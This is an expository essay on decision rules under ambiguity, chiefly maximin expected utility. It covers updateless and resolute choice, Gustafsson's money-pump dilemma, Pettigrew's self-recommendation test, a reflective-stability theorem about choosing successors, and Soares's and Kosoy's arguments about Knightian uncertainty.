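A case known as Parfit's hitchhiker shows why stability might require choosing a whole plan in advance. A driver finds an agent stranded in the desert and will take it to the city only if she foresees that it will pay her $100 on arrival. A separable agent would gain nothing by paying once it was in the city, so the driver foresees that it won't pay and leaves it behind. Beforehand, the agent would choose to turn itself into one that pays, whether it is an expected-utility maximiser or an MMEU agent.

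But an updateless agent can pay the driver and still maximise expected utility, by choosing the policy with the highest average utility. Garrabrant's argument therefore weakens one defence of independence without giving an agent a reason to violate it. If an agent doesn't have to ignore lost branches, Hammond's theorem doesn't show that it must satisfy independence. The agent may still satisfy independence when it ranks policies, and being updateless gives it no reason to rank them by their worst case instead of their average.

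*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 LessWrong post by Ihor, builds on Garrabrant's comment. Ihor compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried to prove for centuries before finding consistent geometries without it. He points out that Hammond's theorem assumes separability, but that dynamic consistency alone protects an agent from money pumps, so an agent can give up both separability and independence. He argues that independence amounts to evaluating each branch as if the others did not exist, which an updateless agent declines to do.

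The logical point is sound, and the updateless MMEU agent is an example of it. Ihor's main example, which is less convincing, comes from ergodicity economics, a programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters, in which an agent maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth. The agent acts as if its utility were the logarithm of wealth when gains and losses multiply its wealth, and as if utility were wealth itself when they add to it. Ihor says this dependence on context violates independence, and that the agent is resolute because it follows a strategy for the whole sequence of bets.

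In the comments, one reader objected that any dynamically consistent agent, including an expected-utility maximiser, sticks to its original plan, so to show that the growth-maximising agent is resolute in McClennen's sense, Ihor would need a case where choosing afresh would lead it to abandon the plan. Another argued that an expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility would behave almost identically over a long series of small bets. Ihor replied that the two differ when gains are additive, because the logarithmic agent remains risk-averse. The reader answered that they differ noticeably only when bets are large relative to wealth, and that ignoring risk is then a poor way to make wealth grow.

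Ihor also offered an example with a safety net. An agent has a 10% chance of getting its choice of a risky gamble that might double or halve its wealth, or a safe $5,000. Otherwise it gets a prize C. Ihor says the agent can prefer the gamble if C is $1 million, but should prefer the safe option if C is nothing. A reader replied that choosing the gamble gives the agent a 5% chance of halving its wealth whatever C is, and that the agent never receives C when it loses the gamble.

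Under MMEU, it is clearer why one branch matters to another. Planning to accept both bets makes the agent's overall chance of winning exactly one half under every prior, which neither bet can do alone. The bet on tails doesn't compensate the agent for losing the bet on heads, since the agent never gets both.

Ihor also discusses an argument for independence that Benja Fallenstein made in 2012. Fallenstein imagined a perfect reasoner that compares complete plans for every situation. She argued that if one result of an experiment would make an action more attractive and the other would make it no less attractive, the action should already be more attractive before the experiment. MMEU violates this in the fair-coin example, because refusing looks better after either result but worse beforehand. Ihor accepts the argument for a reasoner outside time but denies that agents that choose within time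 must imitate it. One reader replied that a resolute or updateless agent also chooses among complete plans, so it doesn't differ from Fallenstein's reasoner in that respect. A better answer to Fallenstein's argument is that an updateless agent never makes the comparison after the result, so there is no later ranking for the earlier one to contradict.

### Gustafsson's dilemma

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised two objections about stability in the comments. One was to the post's original claim that sophisticated choice also protects an agent from money pumps. Thornley pointed out that sophisticated agents sometimes settle for dominated plans, and so pay for what they could have kept for free. Ihor agreed and added a note saying that resolute choice is safer than sophisticated choice.

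Thornley's other objection was that the post did not address Gustafsson's case against resolute choice in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Thornley summarised this case as a dilemma. If the agent prefers to do something else when the time comes to carry out the plan, it acts against its own preferences by carrying it out. If it doesn't, it must have changed its preferences, which does not defend the ones it started with.

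Suppose an MMEU agent planned to accept either bet, and the fair coin has landed heads. If the agent applies MMEU afresh, it prefers refusing bet 1, at 0, to accepting it, at −6. On the first horn of the dilemma, it accepts anyway. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because an agent's preferences over outcomes should already include everything it cares about. Following the plan may be better than never having made it, but that comparison was relevant before the toss. After heads, the alternative to following the plan is to refuse bet 1, which the agent now prefers.

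On the second horn, adopting the plan makes the agent prefer to accept. It escapes the money pump, but Gustafsson argues that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments." He adds that changing one's preferences is an extra option that should be included in the description of the problem and may have a price. Suppose it costs the agent 2 cents to change its preferences and 1 cent to avoid looking at the fair coin. Changing is then worth 3 cents and not looking is worth 4, so the agent pays not to look, as it did before it could change its preferences.

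Gustafsson examines other ways of being resolute. An agent might make itself unable to deviate from the plan, but this too is an extra option that may require giving something up. It might follow the plan only when it has no preference for deviating, but the MMEU agent does prefer to deviate after heads. Or it might care about keeping to its plans, so that "no bet, plan broken" is a worse outcome than "no bet". Gustafsson replies that having adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it, and that caring about keeping to plans resembles caring about sunk costs.

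Ihor can't easily use this last defence either. Thornley had also suggested that some apparent violations of independence disappear once we include feelings such as disappointment in the outcomes. Ihor objected that if we can always add such details, no behaviour could violate the axiom. Adding "plan kept" to the outcomes would be open to the same objection. Gustafsson distinguishes two outcomes only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other, and he thinks a rational agent would not care about keeping to a plan for its own sake.

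Ihor replies to Thornley that a growth-maximising agent avoids both horns of the dilemma. It always prefers to carry out the strategy with the highest growth over the whole sequence. It seems to act against its preferences only if we assume that its real preferences are about what is still possible. As the other commenters' objections suggest, this agent is a weak test case because it may never want to deviate. The updateless MMEU agent is a better test, since applying MMEU afresh after heads would lead it to choose differently.

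Suppose an agent's only preferences are over policies, which it ranks by their worst case under its original priors. This agent avoids the first horn. After heads, it has no separate preference for refusing bet 1, and accepting the bet is part of the policy it ranks highest. A critic could object that the agent refuses bet 1 when no other bet is ever offered, which seems to reveal a preference for refusing. One of Ihor's readers raised a similar point about what an agent's preferences amount to if it always follows the plan. The agent can reply that the single offer was a choice between two other policies, neither of which included a bet on tails.

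An updateless agent escapes the second horn if it has always ranked only policies, because it has then changed nothing. But the agent that pays not to look at the fair coin re-evaluates its options after news, and it would have to stop doing so to become updateless, so Gustafsson's objection applies to it in full. Becoming updateless may well be a good idea for this agent, but that gives us no reason to think that its earlier preferences were stable.

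Gustafsson can still ask why an agent that was always updateless should care, when it knows that the coin landed heads, what it would have done after tails. This objection appeals directly to separability, like the objection to the infra-Bayesian update, and no longer relies on the dilemma between acting against one's preferences and changing them. The two sides disagree about whether to accept separability as a premise.

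An updateless agent's choices also depend on when its priors were fixed. One reader disliked resolute choice because it requires a special moment when the agent fixes its strategy, and real agents don't begin at the start of a game. Suppose one updateless MMEU agent is built before the fair coin is tossed and another is built afterwards, with the result already in its priors. If both know that the coin landed heads and are offered bet 1, the older agent accepts and the newer one refuses. To agree with the older agent, the newer one would have to choose its policy using priors it never held.

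## Would a worst-case agent choose to keep its own decision rule?

An MMEU agent that re-evaluates its options after every piece of news would rather follow a different rule in the fair-coin example. It might still keep MMEU as its general rule if MMEU does well enough in other problems to make up for this one. To find out, we can treat the choice of a decision rule as a decision and let the agent apply MMEU to it.

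### Pettigrew's test

In *On choosing how to choose*, Richard Pettigrew (2023) calls a decision theory self-recommending if an agent that used it to choose among theories could choose that same theory, and self-undermining if the agent would have to choose another. He prefers this test to money pumps, which show only that a rule does badly in one series of choices. A rule that fails in one situation may still be the best one to have overall. But decision theories disagree about how to weigh success in some situations against failure in others, so Pettigrew judges each theory by its own standard.

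In Pettigrew's model, an agent chooses among decision theories while uncertain about the state of the world and which decision problem it will face. A theory's value in each case is the utility of the option it selects. Pettigrew mostly considers problems with two options and two states, where each of the four utilities lies between 0 and 1. The agent considers every combination of utilities equally likely, and believes that the problem it faces is no evidence about the state of the world. It therefore has exact probabilities for the problems, even if it has only a set of priors for the world.

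Expected utility theory passes for any such probabilities because it picks the option with the highest expected utility in each problem, so no other theory can have a higher average across problems. Passing proves little by itself, since a theory that permits every option also passes. Pettigrew claims only that a theory that fails cannot be correct.

### Choosing between two rules for the coin

Suppose a bookmaker will offer either bet 1 or bet 2 on the mystery coin, whose chance of heads, h, is between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent must choose a rule now. It can always accept, or it can follow MMEU with prior-by-prior updating, which refuses whichever bet comes up. If q is the chance that the bookmaker offers bet 1, always accepting has an expected value of

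q × (110h − 50) + (1 − q) × (60 − 110h) cents.

| What the agent knows about q | Always accept, worst case | MMEU, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | +5 | 0 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | +2.8 | 0 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.8 | −1.6 | 0 |
| Nothing | −6 | 0 |

By its own standard, the agent should replace MMEU in the first two cases and keep it in the last two. Always accepting has a positive worst case only if the agent is sure that q is between 3/11 and 8/11 (about 27% and 73%).

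When q is one half, the uncertainty about the coin cancels out, as before. But if the agent knows nothing about q, the worst case is that h is low and the agent is certain to be offered bet 1, with nothing to offset the loss.

### Why MMEU fails

Pettigrew, who calls MMEU "Γ-Maximin", found that it fails his test for many sets of priors. *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* (2022) describes an agent whose probability for one of two states ranges from 0.3 to 0.4. When this agent judges decision rules by their lowest expected utility, it prefers to maximise expected utility with the midpoint, 0.35. Pettigrew later found the same preference for a range of 0.1 to 0.3, and in examples with three states or three options.

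These results come from computer calculations, but a simpler case shows how they arise. Pettigrew (2025), in the lecture handout *Choosing from a point of view*, considers bets offered at a random price. Suppose the agent will be offered either a heads ticket, which pays $1 if the mystery coin landed heads, or a tails ticket, which pays $1 if it landed tails. The price is equally likely to be anywhere from nothing to $1. An MMEU agent pays up to 40 cents for either ticket, while a Bayesian with the midpoint prior, h = 0.5, pays up to 50 cents. An agent that buys at any price below x pays x/2 on average when it buys, so its expected gain from the offer of a heads ticket is x(h − x/2) dollars.

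| Ticket on offer | MMEU, worst case | Midpoint prior, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Heads for certain | 8.0 cents | 7.5 cents |
| Heads or tails, 50% each | 12.0 cents | 12.5 cents |
| Heads or tails, chances unknown | 8.0 cents | 7.5 cents |

If the agent will certainly be offered a heads ticket, it acts like a Bayesian with h = 0.4 and keeps MMEU. If the two tickets are equally likely, it acts as if h were 0.4 when offered heads and 0.6 when offered tails, and a Bayesian who uses the same value for both does better for every h. The agent therefore gives up MMEU when it has exact probabilities for the problems it may face and no single prior fits its choices across them. The same conditions produce Pettigrew's results.

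Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, prove a general version. They assume that the agent has exact probabilities for the decision problems it may face, that these probabilities do not depend on the state of the world, and that no prior is likely to produce a tie between options. An MMEU agent then rejects any strategy that does not almost always match the advice of a single prior in its set. The proof uses a version of a theorem by Abraham Wald, which implies that a strategy that fits no single prior does worse in every state than some strategy that fits one.

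They also give an example based on Ellsberg's urn. The agent is equally likely to face either of these choices:

| Choice | Option | Red | Black | Yellow | Worst-case expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Bet on red | £10 | £0 | £0 | £3.33 |
| First | Bet on black, plus £1 | £1 | £11 | £1 | £1.00 |
| Second | Bet on black or yellow | £0 | £10 | £10 | £6.67 |
| Second | Bet on red or yellow, plus £1 | £11 | £1 | £11 | £4.33 |

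An MMEU agent makes the usual Ellsberg choices: red in the first choice, and black or yellow in the second. Before the agent knows which choice it will face, this strategy has an expected value of £5 whatever the colour of the ball. The opposite strategy has an expected value of £6, so the agent must prefer it.

The 2025 paper is less critical of two other rules for sets of priors. E-Admissibility permits any option that is best under at least one prior, and Maximality rules out an option only if some alternative is better under every prior. In his 2023 draft, Pettigrew counts both as self-undermining, because an agent that picks at random among the permitted options does worse than one that uses the midpoint. Pettigrew and colleagues point out that an agent can follow either rule by choosing one prior from its set and acting on it in every problem, and that the rule never rejects this way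 of choosing. MMEU usually permits only one option in each problem, so the agent has no such freedom.

### Why maximin passes

Maximin, which ignores probabilities, ranks no other rule above itself. *Self-recommending decision theories* (2022) gives a short proof, in which a rule's value is its worst result over every possible problem and state. Suppose some other rule had a better worst result than maximin. In the problem where maximin gets its worst result, the other rule would have to pick an option that does better than that result in every state. No such option can exist, because maximin already picks the option with the best worst case.

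The proof also works for MMEU if we replace the worst result with the lowest expected utility over the set of priors. An MMEU agent with no probabilities for the problems can therefore always keep its rule. The proof works for minimax regret too, if the agent measures regret against the best option in each problem.

Conversely, an agent that applies maximin to the state of the world would reject the rule if it had exact probabilities for the problems it will face. Suppose it will choose between 1 unit of utility for certain and a gamble that pays either 3 units or nothing. The gamble is equally likely to be one that pays if it rains or one that pays if it stays dry. Under maximin, the agent always takes the certain unit, because either gamble could pay nothing. Always gambling has an expected value of 1.5 units whatever the weather, so the agent would do better to give up maximin.

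Minimax regret can fail in the same way. Suppose the agent will be offered a bet that pays $1.10 on heads, at a price equally likely to be 53 or 54 cents. A regret minimiser accepts at either price. The largest expected regret of this rule is 9.5 cents, which occurs if the coin is unfavourable. Accepting only at 53 cents has a largest expected regret of 6 cents, so the agent would choose that rule over its own.

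Maximin and MMEU get opposite verdicts because Pettigrew's maximin agent assumes the worst about both the decision problem and the world, while his MMEU agent assumes the worst only about the world.

Maximin also passes the test rather easily. One possible problem has two options that both pay 0, so every rule has a worst result of 0 and a maximin agent may choose any rule, including its own. Like a satisficer, it is therefore not reflectively stable in Yudkowsky's stricter sense. Pettigrew finds that two other rules pass for similar reasons: maximax, which ranks options by their best outcome, and the Hurwicz criterion, which ranks them by a weighted average of their best and worst outcomes.

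Pettigrew also considers a stricter version of maximin that excludes any option when another is at least as good in every state and better in some. This version passes too, because a rule that never allows such an option in any problem is not itself beaten in this way by another rule. But the same is true of maximising expected utility with a positive probability for every state, so the agent could still switch to that rule.

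Decision rules rank differently when judged by an outside standard. Galeazzi and Galeazzi (2020) simulated competition between rules across various classes of problems. Maximising expected utility was generally beneficial and minimax regret had some support, but maximin always seemed to be at a disadvantage.

### Is it irrational to use a rule that recommends another?

Pettigrew and colleagues give two reasons to count self-undermining against a theory of rational choice. If a self-undermining theory were correct, it would be irrational to follow the correct theory, which they find absurd. Such a theory also forces the agent, when a problem arrives, to choose between what the theory requires now and what it would have had the agent plan beforehand. The agent makes only one choice in these cases, so it cannot blame the result on different selves, as it might with a loss over several choices.

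A defender of MMEU might reply that the rule is meant for ordinary choices, not for choices between rules. Pettigrew and colleagues answer that MMEU's advice is supposed to depend only on probabilities and utilities, and any choice between rules has the same probabilities and utilities as some ordinary choice. The defender would have to explain why the two choices should be treated differently.

Another reply is to change how the agent updates, so that its later choices match the strategy it preferred beforehand. Pettigrew and colleagues accept that this works for theories that depart from expected utility because of attitudes to risk, but they see a significant drawback. The agent would have to change its probabilities when it learned which problem it faced, even if this gave it no evidence about the world. Hanany and Klibanoff's update rule for MMEU has the same drawback.

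The agent could also apply MMEU once to whole strategies and then stick to the best one. Pettigrew says that for agents with sets of priors, this resolute response amounts to permissivism about exact probabilities. On that view, evidence may allow several priors, and an agent may adopt any of them. This is a fair description when the agent has exact probabilities for the problems, except that MMEU does not let the agent choose its prior.

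A more direct objection is to the assumption of exact probabilities. An agent that can only say that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6 is unlikely to have an exact probability for every decision it might face. Pettigrew and colleagues acknowledge that their general results for MMEU and Maximality need this assumption. Yet agents are rarely completely ignorant about which decisions they will face, and even a little knowledge may give them reason to abandon MMEU. In the ticket example, suppose the agent knows that heads and tails tickets each have at least a 10% chance of being offered. Paying up to 42 cents then has a worst-case expected gain of 8.82 cents, compared with 8.80 for MMEU, so the agent should still switch, although it has almost nothing to gain.

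Another objection is that the test proves too much, since causal decision theory would fail it too. In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theorists take both boxes, but they would pay beforehand for a pill that made them take only one, because the predictor would then put more money in the closed box. Pettigrew and colleagues reply that the choice of a rule here changes the problem the agent will face, and they apply their argument only to cases where it does not.

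### A theorem about choosing a successor

The post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* reaches a stronger conclusion from a similar set-up. In a "scenario", an agent has a numbered list of actions, each of which leads to a lottery with known probabilities over finitely many outcomes. An agent is consequentialist, in the post's sense, if its behaviour depends only on this numbered list. This includes agents that don't behave sensibly, such as one that always takes the first action.

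Reflective stability is defined for a leader who must choose a successor. The successor will face one of several scenarios, whose probabilities are known and do not depend on who is chosen, so each candidate gives the leader an overall lottery over outcomes. Choosing among the candidates is itself a scenario. The leader is reflectively stable if, whenever some candidate would produce the same results as the leader in every scenario, the leader chooses that candidate or another with the same overall lottery. The theorem is that a consequentialist agent is reflectively stable in all such set-ups if and only if it maximises expected utility.

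A leader with inconsistent tastes in drinks illustrates the idea behind the proof. In scenario A, it can choose a 50% or a 40% chance of tea, with coffee otherwise, and it picks 50%. In scenario B, it can choose a 20% or a 30% chance of tea, and it picks 20%. A loyal successor would do the same. In scenario C, every action gives a 30% chance of tea.

| Equally likely scenarios | First candidate | Second candidate |
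|---|---|---|
| A and B | Loyal: picks 50% and 20%, so 35% overall | Picks 50% and 30%, so 40% overall |
| A and C | Picks 40% and gets 30%, so 35% overall | Loyal: picks 50% and gets 30%, so 40% overall |

The leader sees the same list in both cases, with the first candidate giving a 35% chance of tea and the second a 40% chance. To be stable, it must choose the first candidate in one case and the second in the other. But a consequentialist leader must behave the same way whenever it sees the same list, so it cannot be stable.

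In general, a stable consequentialist cannot turn down a shift in probabilities in one scenario and the opposite shift in another. The post treats lotteries as points in space and shows that the shifts the agent turns down form a convex set. A flat surface therefore separates these shifts from their opposites, so the agent always picks the lottery furthest in one fixed direction. Distance in that direction is expected utility. If several lotteries are equally far, the agent breaks the tie with a second direction, then a third if necessary, so it is never indifferent between different lotteries.

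### Which assumption does a worst-case agent break?

The theorem doesn't directly rule out MMEU, because it covers only lotteries with known probabilities, and an MMEU agent ranks these by expected utility. To apply the theorem's conditions to the mystery coin, we can list what each action pays if the coin landed heads and if it landed tails. A leader chooses between a successor that refuses both bets and one that accepts whichever it is offered. A fair coin will decide which bet the successor is offered, so the accepting successor has an expected gain of 5 cents whether the mystery coin landed heads or tails.

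| Leader | Does only the list matter? | Does it choose a successor like itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Applies MMEU afresh to each list | Yes | No |
| Applies MMEU once to whole plans | No | Yes |
| Takes the worst case of each bet, then averages | No | Yes |

The leader that applies MMEU afresh would refuse both bets itself but appoints the successor that accepts them.

The leader that plans ahead would accept, and it appoints a successor that also accepts. This leader is not consequentialist in the post's sense, because it accepts bet 1 when a fair coin selected the bet but refuses it when no other bet was possible, even though the actions and payoffs are the same in both cases. The post defines reflective stability only for consequentialist leaders, so the theorem does not imply that this leader is unstable.

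The last leader shows that the post's consequentialism differs from separability. Its choices are separable because it ignores branches that are no longer possible. It values the accepting successor at −6 cents and appoints the one that refuses, but it would take a certain 5 cents if offered it directly. Its behaviour therefore depends on whether a payoff comes from an immediate choice or through a successor. This is compatible with separability, because the successor's choices are still to come, but not with the post's definition of consequentialism.

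The theorem also depends on what counts as an outcome. One reader of the post argued that if outcomes include the agent's own actions, the consequentialism condition is trivial, and if they don't, it is false of people, who may want to climb a mountain for its own sake. The author replied that the proof treats outcomes as arbitrary labels but requires that any action could lead to any of them. This means an action can't be part of its own outcome, because climbing the mountain would then have to lead with certainty, in some scenario, to not having climbed it. He accepted that caring directly about actions is probably not unreasonable, and that the theorem doesn't hold for agents that do. It also doesn't hold for an agent that values keeping to its plan for its own sake, because in no scenario could breaking the plan lead to having kept it.

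## Is worst-case choice a good rule even where it is stable?

An MMEU agent that chooses a whole policy once, using its original priors, sees nothing to gain from changing its rule, but the rule could still be bad. Soares (2014), in *Knightian uncertainty*, argues against MMEU without relying on money pumps or an agent's wish to rewrite itself. He says MMEU does not even make an agent cautious, although caution is much of its appeal.

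### The Game of Drawers

In Soares's example, an agent faces one of two boxes and must open drawer A or drawer B. It has no probability for which box it faces, but it knows the chances inside each drawer.

| | Drawer A | Drawer A, expected | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,300 | +$3 | +$2 |
| Box 2 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,500 | +$5 | +$10 |
| Worst expected value | | +$3 | +$2 |

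If every dollar is worth one unit of utility, and the set of priors allows any probability for each box, the MMEU agent opens drawer A. It then loses $1,000 in 99% of cases, although drawer B guarantees a gain. Soares expects most people to choose B.

The agent is cautious only about which box it faces, and within a box it averages over good and bad luck as a Bayesian does. This caution leads it to gamble, because it considers only Box 1 and ignores the $10 in Box 2. A Bayesian who values every dollar equally and thinks the boxes equally likely expects $4 from A and $6 from B, and so opens B. It would open A only if it thought the probability of Box 1 was above 5/6. A minimax-regret agent also opens B, since its largest shortfall is $1 for B and $5 for A.

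MMEU chooses A only if some prior in the set gives Box 1 a probability above 5/6, so an agent with a little evidence about the boxes might well choose B. But no set of priors protects the agent against gambles with known odds, so people who adopt MMEU to avoid ruinous bets have misunderstood what it does.

### Should caution go into the utilities?

Soares thinks caution belongs in the conversion from money to utility. He imagines a thousand-sided die and a choice between $100 for certain and a gamble that costs $898 if the die lands on 1 and pays $101 otherwise. The gamble pays a tenth of a cent more on average, but Soares would take the $100 because losing $898 would hurt him more than the extra dollars would help. If the same numbers were units of utility, he would take the gamble, because they would already include his fear of loss, his regret afterwards and any concern for fairness between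 lucky and unlucky outcomes.

One of his readers offered a case from programming. One algorithm usually responds in 120 milliseconds but occasionally takes 20 seconds, for an average of 125 milliseconds. Another averages 150 milliseconds and never takes longer than 200. Most programmers would prefer the second. Another reader replied that a 20-second delay can break every program that is waiting for the answer, so the harm is far more than proportional to the length of the delay. An expected-utility maximiser that counts this harm will also choose the second algorithm.

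An MMEU agent can use this remedy too, which weakens the Game of Drawers as an argument against MMEU. Suppose the agent has $10,000 and its utility is the logarithm of its wealth. Drawer A is then about as bad as losing $770 for certain, whichever box it is in, so a Bayesian and an MMEU agent would both open B.

Curved utilities also explain some choices that look like ambiguity aversion. Soares would refuse to pay $1,000,000 for a ticket that pays $2,000,001 if a coin lands heads, and would refuse the matching bet on tails, but he would accept both together for a sure gain of $1. Losing a million dollars would hurt him more than winning a million would help, which explains these choices without a set of priors.

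The explanation does not work for small stakes. In Soares's original coin example, each bet gains 60 cents or loses 50. Someone with logarithmic utility who considers the coin fair would refuse such a bet only if they had less than $3. The explanation also cannot account for the choices in Ellsberg's urn, where every bet pays the same prize or nothing. Utilities therefore cannot replace ambiguity aversion. Soares accepts this because he regards ambiguity aversion as a bias.

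### Odds of a billion to one

Suppose Anabel and Zara have finished a tennis match, and a trusted friend gives an agent a complicated logical sentence that is true exactly when Anabel won. The agent has not yet worked out whether the sentence is true, but it knows that once it has, it will give Anabel's victory a probability of either 0 or 1. In Soares's example, the agent therefore lets its set of priors for her victory run from 0 to 1. A bookmaker then offers it billion-to-one odds on the player of its choice. Whichever player it considers backing, one of its priors gives her zero probability of having won, so the agent refuses the bet.

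An MMEU agent that commits to whole plans can toss a fair coin to decide which player to back. It then has an even chance of winning under every prior, so a $1 stake has an expected gain of about $500 million. But if the bookmaker takes bets only on Anabel, the coin doesn't help, and the agent refuses at any odds.

The agent refuses the bet at any odds because its set of probabilities includes 0 and 1. It has good reason to leave these out, because they are the probabilities it would have after doing the calculation, which it hasn't done. If its lowest probability for Anabel is instead one in a million, it accepts a bet on her at anything better than 999,999 to 1. But it still turns down 500,000 to 1, even though, as far as it can tell, she is as likely to have won as her opponent. With a less extreme set, the agent refuses fewer favourable bets, but it still refuses some.

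### Two Bayesian imitations

Soares also describes two expected-utility maximisers that make the same choices as an MMEU agent. He considers both of them mad, and thinks this counts against MMEU.

The first, Paranoid Perry, believes that nature resolves every ambiguity after Perry has chosen, and always against Perry. If Perry bets on heads, nature picks a coin that favours tails, and vice versa. Perry believes this even if the coin has already landed. Perry refuses two-to-one odds on either player in a lopsided tennis match because it expects whichever player it backs to be the weaker one. It speculates that nature can alter the past, or that the bookmaker has simulated Perry and knows whom it will pick.

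The second, Cautious Caul, believes that each possible weighting of the coin is real in some part of the world, and that each part contains a copy of Caul. It cares only about the copy facing the worst odds, and which copy that is depends on what Caul does. Caul still gambles with ordinary probabilities. If the weaker tennis player wins one match in a hundred, Caul will accept odds of 100 to 1 on either player, because even the copy facing the worst odds then expects to gain a cent on a $1 bet.

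Soares would ask an agent that uses MMEU, "Why ain't you rich?" An agent like Perry would answer that nature hates it, and Soares would reply that he played the same games and did well. An agent like Caul would answer that it is richer in another part of the world. But in the Game of Drawers, Caul's copy in front of Box 1 probably lost $1,000, while Soares's own copy there certainly gained $2.

The argument from these imitations is weaker than it looks. Two agents can make the same choices for different reasons, and an MMEU agent need not believe that nature is hostile. The imitations also rely on unusual freedom in setting probabilities and utilities. Perry's probability of heads depends on its bet, and Caul's utilities depend on which option it takes. A Bayesian with this much freedom can imitate any rule that gives each option a score, even an absurd one, so Perry and Caul are strange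 partly because of how Soares built them. Still, an MMEU agent that neither expects a hostile world nor cares only about the worst one needs some other reason to look only at the minimum.

Soares adds that MMEU agents must play defensively forever, however favourable the results they see. This is true for some sets of priors. Suppose someone tosses the mystery coin repeatedly, and each prior assigns probability 1 to a single weighting between 0.4 and 0.6. With prior-by-prior updating, no run of results will change that range. But an agent can learn from the tosses if each of its priors spreads probability over many weightings. Suppose these priors differ only as much as two imaginary earlier tosses would make them differ. After 98 real tosses with 49 heads, they put the chance of heads on the next toss between 49% and 51%, and the agent now accepts either of Soares's original bets.

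### Which unknowns should count?

An agent using MMEU must decide which of its uncertainties to describe with a set and which with ordinary probabilities. One of Soares's readers asked why the agent should minimise over the mystery coin's weighting but not over the side it landed on, since it knows neither. Minimising over both would mean refusing any chance of a loss, however small, so the agent needs a reason to minimise over the weighting alone.

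The literature often starts from the economist Frank Knight, who separated measurable risk from uncertainty in a stricter sense. According to *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, such uncertainty exists when people can imagine the outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. The article argues that such uncertainty is real, and calls maximin a tempting response with serious problems. Knight's distinction does not settle how to treat the mystery coin, which, like nearly everything people bet on, lies between complete ignorance and known odds. The agent knows a good deal about the coin's weighting but does not know it exactly.

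Soares's readers suggested two other ways to distinguish Knightian uncertainty from ordinary uncertainty. One proposed that people call uncertainty Knightian when the bookmaker might already know the answer. This fits many examples, but a Bayesian can be just as suspicious of bookmakers. Another proposed basing the distinction on the limits of computation. An ideal reasoner might average over every computer program that could be generating its observations, giving more weight to shorter programs. No real agent can calculate this average, but it may be able to prove upper and lower bounds on an option's expected utility. MMEU would then choose the option with the highest provable lower bound. The set would at least come from something other than the agent's taste, but the bounds would depend on how much the agent had managed to prove.

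The rule becomes useless if the set of priors admits too many possibilities. Soares notes that the worst case in any complex situation is far worse than losing a bet. For example, the laws of physics might have been a deception, and everyone might be about to suffer terribly. If an agent's set of priors barely limits the probability of such possibilities, every option looks dreadful, and the agent chooses between options by tiny differences in how dreadful they are. Suppose a disaster would reduce utility by a million units, and the set lets its probability reach 5% if the agent stays at home and 5.01% if it goes out. The agent will then go out only if doing so brings a benefit of more than 100 units. The upper limits on probability determine the choice, although they are the part of the set that the evidence supports least. Soares therefore calls the unknowns that MMEU treats cautiously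 an arbitrary subset of everything that might go wrong.

He still allows that MMEU can be a useful rule of thumb, because people tend to be overconfident, most goods matter less the more of them one has, and strangers who offer bets often know something the other person doesn't. People also usually picture the worst case as losing the bet rather than the end of the world, so they apply the rule to a sensible range of possibilities without noticing.

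### Assuming the worst only of what cannot be learned

Kosoy answers the charge of paralysis more systematically, by appealing to the ordinary prior that an infra-Bayesian agent holds over its hypotheses. One hypothesis might put an upper limit on the agent's chance of having a stroke in the next few seconds. If the limit holds, the agent can learn this and plan accordingly. In her account, the agent assumes the worst only about features of the world that it could never learn.

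Suppose one hypothesis caps the chance of a stroke at one in a million, another sets no limit, and a stroke is worth 0 whatever the agent was doing. Under the second hypothesis, the worst case is a certain stroke, so every option scores 0. Each option's overall score is a weighted average of its worst-case scores under the two hypotheses, so the first hypothesis alone determines the ranking.

The same approach works in the Game of Drawers. Suppose one hypothesis makes the two boxes equally likely and another leaves their probabilities completely open. If the first gets more than a third of the weight, the highest possible probability of Box 1 falls below 5/6, and the agent opens drawer B.

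Kosoy also argues that Bayesians have trouble justifying their own priors. They often do so by saying that the universe is simple. But the ideal method of prediction that favours simple programs is uncomputable, so a real agent can use only a bounded version of it. Justifying that version in the same way would require assuming that the whole universe is easy to compute as well as simple, which she considers false. Her agent assumes only that the universe has some simple, easily computed regularities that it can exploit, and takes the worst case over the rest.

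Kosoy's approach builds a better set of priors and answers the objection about imaginary catastrophes well, but it does not fully solve the problem of where the set comes from, because the set must still be chosen. The agent needs an exact weight for each hypothesis, and each hypothesis still contains a set with exact boundaries. For example, the agent opens drawer A if it puts a weight of 0.3 on equally likely boxes, but drawer B if the weight is 0.4. The weighted hypotheses also combine into one large set of priors, so the agent's first choice is still an MMEU choice.

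### Is a single prior less arbitrary?

Defenders of imprecise probabilities reply that Bayesians must make an even more arbitrary choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, a common motivation for using sets of probability functions is that a single function seems to attribute more definite attitudes to people than they have reason to hold. Bradley's doctoral thesis on decisions under scientific uncertainty rejects several standard arguments that beliefs must be exact probabilities, including those based on sure-loss bets and on accuracy. *Should you go with your best guess?* concedes that the exact boundaries of a set are arbitrary too, but argues that choosing them is less arbitrary than picking one distribution.

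These arguments support having a set of priors but don't settle how to make decisions with it. *Should you go with your best guess?* itself recommends Maximality, which permits choosing either drawer in the Game of Drawers because neither is better under every prior. Maximality also permits, but doesn't require, taking a billion-to-one bet on Anabel.

The defence is less convincing for MMEU, because MMEU's choices depend so heavily on the boundary of the agent's set of probabilities. If the lowest chance of heads on the mystery coin is 0.454, the agent refuses Soares's bet on heads, and if it is 0.455, the agent accepts. A Bayesian's choice can also depend on the third decimal place, but the Bayesian is at least using a best estimate. The MMEU agent relies on the boundary of a set that it adopted because it could not settle on an exact probability. With Maximality, moving the boundary past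 this threshold only changes whether refusing is permitted.

Maximality has its own drawback. In an online debate about imprecise probabilities, a critic complained that when the set of probabilities is wide enough to matter, the rule permits nearly everything, just as maximin makes every option look terrible. A defender answered that this may be the right result for someone who cares equally about all consequences into the distant future and knows very little about them, and that people should not adopt sharper beliefs just to get clearer advice. The critic thought a rule with such results was a disaster whatever its motivation.

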